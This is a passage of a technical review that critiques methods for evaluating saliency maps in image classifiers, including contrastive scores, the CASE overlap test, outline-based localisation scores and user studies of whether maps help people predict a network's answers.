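The averages over 10,000 ImageNet photographs point the same way. These are for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM as the underlying method:

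| Maps | CAUC (× 10⁻³) | CDROP (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 5.78 | 8.21 |
| One-stage, by subtraction | 7.19 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary | 7.54 | 6.84 |
| One-stage, by multiplication | 7.68 | 5.22 |

The two-stage maps also came first with RISE in place of Grad-CAM, and on GoogleNet. (One sentence in the paper ranks multiplication above subtraction, but its tables have the opposite order throughout.)

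However, the test favours the two-stage maps because it compares each label with the others in its confusion cluster, which the second stage is designed to do and the ordinary maps are not. The result supports subtracting the right rivals, but it doesn't establish that the latent tree finds better rivals than WordNet would, because the main tables include no version of CWOX with WordNet groups. The two might well agree on cellos and guitars, so a comparison would be more informative on photographs such as the screwdrivers.

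### Thresholds and multiplied probabilities

Elisha and colleagues criticise both scores. They first object to the threshold, which suits maps that are mostly zeros. Transformer explanations are often dense, so the threshold may keep only a small part of the area they mark, and the result becomes unstable.

This seems right, and the problem isn't limited to transformers. Squaring every value in a map leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, but a pixel at 0.6 of the maximum drops to 0.36 and no longer passes the threshold, so both scores change. A single extreme pixel can also raise the maximum so much that nearly all other pixels fall below half of it. Masking a fixed fraction of the image, as Elisha and colleagues do, avoids both problems.

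Their second objection is that a product comes out misleadingly low when the rival class starts with a low probability, which is why they subtract probabilities in their own contrastive score. They count this as penalising a good map. But a lower CAUC is better, as they mark in their own results table, so a misleadingly low value would reward the map undeservedly.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that $P_c(1-P_{C'})$ is almost the same as $P_c$ when the rival's probability is near zero, so the score becomes ordinary deletion. The score also barely separates different outcomes once $P_c$ is small. Suppose masking has reduced "cello" to 0.05. If "violin" is at 0, the product is 0.05, and if "violin" has risen to 0.90, the product is 0.005. Only the second map found what separates the two instruments, yet the scores differ by only 0.045. Subtracting $P_{C'}$ from $P_c$ instead gives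 0.05 and −0.85, a difference of 0.90.

Elisha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On both of their convolutional networks and all three datasets, CAUC ranks the five explanation methods in the same order as plain deletion. The contrastive score therefore adds little to the non-contrastive one for choosing a method.

The product does have one advantage over their difference. Because lower values are better, a mask that removes nothing gets a bad CAUC.

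### CASE and the overlap test

*CASE*, by Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, uses the model's confusions more simply. For each class, their explanation method, also called CASE, takes the three classes that the network most often predicts by mistake and modifies Grad-CAM to remove what the class shares with them.

Let $\gamma_u$ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the last layer's activity, and $\bar\gamma$ the average of the same gradient for the three confused classes. CASE subtracts the part of $\gamma_u$ that points along $\bar\gamma$:

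$$\gamma_u^{\perp}=\gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma.$$

The remainder replaces the ordinary gradient in making the map. For a tiger shark, this should remove the marine features it shares with a great white and leave the details that distinguish the two.

The choice of confused classes may be unreliable. The networks in the paper classified about 80% of a sample correctly. With 50 validation photographs per class, that means around ten mistakes per class, so the third most confused class might be chosen because of a single photograph. This seems to matter little in practice, since using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three barely changed the results.

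Williamson and colleagues tested whether explanation methods distinguish between classes at all by making a map for each of the network's top two labels on each photograph. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured the share of pixels the two sets had in common. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels by chance. A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%, a generous threshold.

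These are the p-values for correctly classified ImageNet photographs. A value below 0.05 is a pass. All the methods except CASE are Grad-CAM or variants that weight the feature maps differently. The last two columns are for the same DenseNet-201 network, with maps from different layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
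| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |

Grad-CAM fails on three of the four networks, even though its main attraction was that its maps move from the cat to the dog when the target class changes. The photograph in that example showed the two animals in different places, whereas the top two labels for an ImageNet photograph are often rival names for one object. Grad-CAM's coarse maps for "tabby" and "tiger cat" may both have to cover the same cat.

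### One network, two layers

The most surprising results are in the DenseNet columns, where every method passes with the last convolutional layer but four of the six fail with the normalisation layer shortly after it. The network and the photographs are the same in both cases, so the test doesn't measure a property of the explanation method alone.

Williamson and colleagues first suspected that the result was an accident of training, so they retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 five times. Every method passed every time. They attribute the difference between the layers to sparse activity in the convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active per class, compared with roughly 1,050 in the normalisation layer. They suggest that these few active channels are highly specific to their classes.

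DenseNet's design suggests a more mundane explanation. Each convolution in its last block adds 32 channels to a growing stack, and the classifier uses the whole stack of 1,920. Having just under 20 active channels in the last convolution is therefore not sparse, because it is about the same proportion as 1,050 out of 1,920. Maps from this layer also leave out more than 98% of the channels that the classifier uses, so although they may well differ between classes, those differences reflect only a small part of the evidence. The normalisation layer covers all 1,920 channels, but the standard methods fail on it.

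If this is right, a method can pass the overlap test by explaining less of the network. Low overlap is then evidence of faithfulness only if the layer is chosen in advance for a good reason.

### Class-specific maps that lose under masking

Williamson and colleagues also ran a masking test. They removed the top 5% of pixels and recorded how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On DenseNet and ResNet-50, CASE did about as well as the other methods, and on ConvNeXt it beat two of them. VGG-19 was the exception:

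| Method | Passes the overlap test on VGG-19? | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | no | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | no | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | no | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | no | 0.133 |
| CASE | yes | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | 0.102 |

The only two methods with clearly class-specific maps take the last two places. The differences between CASE, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are too small to mean anything, but LayerCAM and Score-CAM are significantly ahead. (The paper's discussion also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its table has Grad-CAM++ well behind.)

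Williamson and colleagues reply that the pixels that distinguish a class are not always those that support it most. Masking the shark's whole body lowers the "tiger shark" score more than masking only its stripes. This is a fair point, and the masking test should therefore measure the change in the gap between the top two classes instead of the change in the top class alone. Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar test on bird photographs, and the contrastive maps did much better than the ordinary ones.

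Without such a test, the overlap result is weak evidence for CASE, because the method produces low overlap almost by construction. In the simplest case, two classes are each other's only confused class. If their gradients are (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, CASE turns them into (1.12, −0.84) and (−0.84, 1.12), which have a cosine of −0.96. In general, if the original gradients have cosine $q$, the new ones have cosine $-q$, so the more evidence two classes share, the more nearly opposite their CASE gradients become. With three confused classes the effect is less exact, but the top two labels will often be among each other's confused classes.

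### When overlap is the right answer

A more basic difficulty with the test is that two similar classes may really depend on the same pixels. If a network recognises both beagles and English foxhounds by their ears and muzzle, faithful maps for the two classes should overlap heavily. By contrast, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied LRP to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant and got the same map for both classes, with both animals marked. This overlap is clearly a fault, because the animals are in different parts of the picture.

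A 50% threshold can't separate these cases. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle, but their test applies one threshold to whichever class comes second. Here are invented overlaps for three methods on a photograph of a beagle:

| Method | With English foxhound | With tabby | With school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
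| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the foxhound is the second label, A and B fail and C passes. Yet only A ignores the class, while B behaves as an answer to "why beagle?" should. C might be a good contrastive method, or it might be producing noise. To tell A from B, the test needs several alternative classes and a measure of how far each is from the first, as in the heatmap comparisons on CIFAR-100.

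### Whose distances to use

WordNet distances would work for beagles and school buses but not for screwdrivers and syringes. Distances based on the model's confusions would work for all of these, and for datasets that have no class hierarchy. They also guarantee that a contrast involves an alternative to which the network gives substantial probability.

Their drawback is that they reproduce any faults in the model or its training data. Kisel and colleagues used similar clustering to look for faults in ImageNet. They grouped the classes on which a strong network made many errors, reviewed the groups by hand, and ended up with 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some groups contain near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", for which a contrastive map has little to explain except the habits of the people who labelled the photographs.

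Other groups contain things that appear together, such as a sea anemone and an anemone fish. The latent tree of Xie and colleagues pairs "mouse" with "computer keyboard" for the same reason, and they treat the pair as one composite object. This makes sense for explaining the whole output, but it would be misleading in a masking score. If masking hides the mouse completely and the network predicts the keyboard beside it, the map has correctly located the mouse, but the score would record only a small change because the two classes are neighbours in the tree. WordNet distances have the opposite problem with the syringe.

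A confusion count also doesn't show why two classes are confused. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) considers three possible sources: visual similarity, dataset bias and the way the model encodes relations between labels. A confusion cluster treats all three alike. Suppose a network relies on snow and often mistakes huskies for snowplows. Its clusters would put the two classes together, so the score would count a switch from one to the other as a small error and hide the reliance on snow, which is what a user most needs to know about. An outside hierarchy would count the switch as a large error.

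Scores based on each model's own groups are also hard to compare across models. A network that confuses many classes has broad groups, so more of its label changes would count as short steps.

A sensible compromise would be to compute both the WordNet distance and the confusion-based distance, then look at the pairs of classes where they differ most. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs, and ranking them by the difference between the two distances takes almost no computation. *Semantic Depth Matters* does something similar with distances taken from a network's weights. One of the odd pairs it found was "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish, probably because photographs often show them together. Where the two distances agree, either can be used to score a map. Someone would need to look at the photographs for the remaining pairs, because the list would mix objects that look alike, such as a syringe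 and a screwdriver, with objects that share a background, such as a snowplow and a husky in snow.

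## Checking label-free scores against segmentations and human users

A class hierarchy replaces the people who would otherwise outline objects or judge saliency maps, so it matters whether its scores agree with theirs. Ghidini and colleagues began to check this on a small scale with their ladybug photograph.

### The outline of a ladybug

The simpler of their two outline scores is Area Focus. Let $m_i$ be the importance of pixel $i$ and $p$ the share of the picture that the object fills. Then

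$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac1p\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{inside}}m_i-\sum_{\text{outside}}m_i}{\sum_i|m_i|},\qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{AF}}=\frac12\left(\frac{\sum_{\text{inside}}m_i-\sum_{\text{outside}}m_i}{\sum_i|m_i|}+1\right).$$

Ghidini and colleagues include $1/p$ to correct for the size of the object, but this factor cancels when they rescale the score to run from 0 to 1. For a map without negative values, the rescaled score is the share of importance inside the outline. A map with the same value everywhere gets 0.05 if the object fills 5% of the photograph and 0.5 if it fills half. This dependence on size does no harm on a single photograph, but it would distort an average over many.

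Negative values also produce odd scores. A map that totals +6 on the ladybug and −4 on the background scores a perfect 1, the same as a map that marks only the ladybug.

Border Focus divides each pixel's importance by $1+d_i$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the outline in pixels, and then makes the same comparison. It is meant to favour maps that trace the contour, but the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so a map that marks one spot in the middle of the ladybug also scores 1. The weights do change the penalty for importance outside the outline. Suppose a map has 8 units of importance nine pixels inside the outline and 2 units outside it. Area Focus is 0.8 wherever the 2 units are. Border Focus is 0.29 if they touch the outline and 0.89 if they are 19 pixels away, so a slight blur over the edge lowers the score more than a false mark further away.

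LIME and Grad-CAM matched the ladybug's outline best, and the other four methods did poorly, including the three that led on deletion and insertion. Ghidini and colleagues conclude that LIME and Grad-CAM are closer to human perception and that those three are closer to what the model uses. One image is little evidence for this. They also treat agreement with an outline as agreement with people, although no participant looked at the maps.

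In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had 200 crowd workers rate Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.268 with how well the maps matched the animals' outlines, so an outline isn't a very good guide to which maps people like. The correlation was 0.428 when the maps were compared instead with masks that combined ten annotators' choices of the most telling areas, which for animals were often the faces. Raters also minded highlighted background less than missing parts of the animal, whereas Area Focus counts both.

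### When a correct map leaves the outline

The more serious objection is that a faithful map gets a low Area Focus when the network relies on the background, as one did when it used snow to recognise wolves.

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) tested how much an outline score depends on the network. They trained a DenseNet to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays, for which radiologists had outlined the relevant areas. They then fine-tuned one copy to produce Grad-CAM maps inside the outlines and another to produce them outside. The hit rate below is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the outline. Diagnostic AUC measures how well the network separates sick from healthy patients, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

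| Condition | Fine-tuning | Diagnostic AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | none | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | maps inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | maps outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | none | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | maps inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | maps outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method is Grad-CAM in every row, and the diagnoses are about equally good, yet the hit rate for the second condition goes from 0.93 to 0.00. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure the network and explanation method together, and mainly reflect the network. An earlier benchmark study had attributed low agreement with radiologists to the explanation methods.

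I would read the experiment slightly differently.

The fine-tuning rewarded the maps themselves, so a network may have learned to produce a different Grad-CAM map while still using the same parts of the X-ray. Baniecki and colleagues accept that training can change an explanation without hurting performance. A hit rate of 0.00 doesn't show whether the network now uses areas outside the outline, which would make the map faithful, or still uses the area inside it, which would make the map wrong. A deletion test on all three networks might help to distinguish these cases.

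Visual inspection cannot show whether an unexpected map comes from a failed explanation method or from a flawed model, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. An outline drawn by a person can record only the features responsible for the true label, not those that influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the two and uses artificial data to establish which features influence the prediction.

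### Five scores on the same birds

Outlines are more useful for comparing networks, provided the explanation method stays the same. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) uses them to compare two copies of a vision transformer that identify 200 bird species. One copy first trained on species labels and the other on written descriptions of the birds. Both then trained on the labels and reached similar accuracies of 85.7% and 84.7%.

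Kibria and Lafond report two masking scores and three localisation scores. Background share is the fraction of importance outside the bird's outline, which for these maps equals one minus the rescaled Area Focus. Part emphasis divides the average importance around marked body parts, such as the beak, by the average on the rest of the bird. Earth mover's distance measures how far the importance would have to move to match a map of those parts.

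They used two explanation methods. Attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights and ignores the class, while the gradient-weighted version depends on the class.

| Score | Better | Gradient-weighted, labels first | Gradient-weighted, descriptions first | Rollout, labels first | Rollout, descriptions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most important first | low | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
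| Masking, least important first | high | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.714 |
| Background share | low | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Part emphasis | high | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Earth mover's distance | low | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.133 |

The network that started with descriptions does better on four of the five scores with either method. Kibria and Lafond take its lower score in the top row to mean that it depends more on the regions its maps highlight. But it also loses confidence faster when masking starts with the least important regions, so it may be more sensitive to masking of any kind. The gap between the two masking orders is larger for the network that started with labels (0.595 against 0.572 with gradient weighting, and 0.662 against 0.624 with rollout). On a second dataset, of cats and dogs, the gap is larger for the network that started with descriptions. Masking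 in random order would show how much of the drop in confidence is unrelated to the maps.

Rollout beats the gradient-weighted version on four of the five scores for both networks, even though it produces the same map whichever species it is meant to explain. A map can therefore score well on both faithfulness and localisation without being specific to a particular class. Comparing near and distant classes on an intact photograph can detect this failure.

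### Predicting what the network will answer

If a map helps someone understand a network, that person should get better at predicting its answers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse. They first saw the network's results on 12 similar photographs: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph in question. A separately chosen half saw the network's classification scores.

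Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The classification scores made no significant difference, and neither the maps nor the scores made participants more confident.

Maps did change what participants noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features participants mentioned with maps and 54.6% without. The maps may have drawn attention away from lighting or contrast, which a heatmap cannot easily show. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right far more often than it was. The study wasn't designed to compare these kinds of error, but predicting errors is one of the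 main reasons to want an explanation.

The 2018 paper that introduced TCAV, a popular test of concept sensitivity, reported an experiment with a better-defined right answer. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, which were always correct in some training sets and random in others. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture. Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph) and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

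Maps can help a great deal on some tasks, however. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted its answers on new photographs without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map could otherwise give away the answer without explaining anything. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training examples is

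$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})},$$

and the overall score summarises three rounds of training. A value of 1 means no benefit. One task used a network that separated huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, another used two families of leaves, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. The control map marked visually striking areas without using the network.

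| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, participants predicted 84.1% of the husky network's answers in the last round, against 62.9% without maps. The maps helped by showing that the network relied on the background, but an outline score would penalize them for highlighting it. Vanilla gradient was near the bottom on this task and tied for first on leaves, so there may be no single ranking of methods by usefulness that an automatic score could match.

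No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the network used, but not which feature of that part. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

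### Automatic scores and human performance

Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with the deletion score. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and some methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Six methods on three tasks give only 18 points, and on one task no method helped, so the data are better evidence against a strong positive relation than for a negative one.

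Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, set a more practical task. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

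| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class's score. On ImageNet, neither explanation method was significantly better than a map unrelated to the classifier. On dogs, extremal perturbation made people significantly less accurate. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs in the pool, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67% and beaten all five groups on dogs.

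Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores with people's accuracy on photographs that the network classified correctly. No correlation was above 0.22. This may be partly because only a few people saw each combination of photograph and map, which makes the accuracy for a single photograph noisy and lowers any correlation.

The wider literature is also mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that maps sometimes improve people's performance, but commonly have no effect or even make it worse. The task mattered more than the explanation method, which had surprisingly little influence. Maps usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, and judge the image only when the AI was right. Müller also reports that automatic scores typically diverge from user study results, whether the scores measure fidelity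 to the model or similarity to the areas people choose.

### User studies from 2026

Recent studies give little reason to revise this conclusion, partly because many measure something else. *SACX*, published in November 2026, introduced a heatmap showing what an image lacks that would make it look like another class. Its 45 participants preferred this map to a Grad-CAM map of the other class in 63.9% of trials on average (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 71.7%). This is encouraging for contrastive maps, but people may prefer a map that doesn't help them predict what the network will do.

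Surgeons were less enthusiastic about saliency maps in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (October 2026), giving them the lowest mean satisfaction score of the techniques they rated. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the system focuses but not how confident it is. Others wanted more attention to the transitional areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous.

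Two other designs come closer to what a hierarchy-based score needs. *AtomEx* (2026) had 30 people predict a classifier's answers without knowing which category it detected, although they studied a scorecard of image parts instead of a heatmap. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested class sensitivity with human users by showing 200 people heatmaps for photographs with at least two objects and asking which object the model was focusing on. The photographs could easily pair two breeds of dog as well as a dog and a bus, though a faithful map might not let anyone tell the breeds apart.

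### What a hierarchy-based score implies for a user

A trajectory or group score measures how the network's answer changes under masking, so a good score doesn't show that a person could use the map to predict the network's answer for the next photograph. The fox experiment suggests that the gap between a good score and a map people can use is greatest for sibling classes. A contrastive map could correctly mark the ears that separate two breeds without showing the user what to look for in them.

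A poor score doesn't prove that a map is useless either, because the side effects of masking can lower the score of a good map. But an unfaithful map misleads users who find it convincing, so it is still worth checking faithfulness before running a user study.

No published study appears to have correlated a hierarchy-based score with human performance. Elisha and colleagues describe their framework as aligned with human users, but they evaluated it on saliency methods, networks and datasets and did not measure whether its scores predict what users can do. People might well ask the questions in the framework, but it is still unknown whether the highest-scoring maps help people answer them.

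The missing study would be fairly cheap, at around $1,200. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and the study would test their six methods, the control and the group without maps on three pairs of classes, such as two breeds of cat, a cat and a dog, and a cat and a bus. Researchers could then compare each method's usefulness with its trajectory and group scores at each distance.

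Six methods are too few for a firm answer from any one pair of classes. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) ranked six vision models by how well people's clicks matched the models' heatmaps, then repeated the ranking with a different explanation method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.714, but with only six models the p-value was 0.111. A convincing study would need more methods or more pairs of classes, including several pairs of close siblings.
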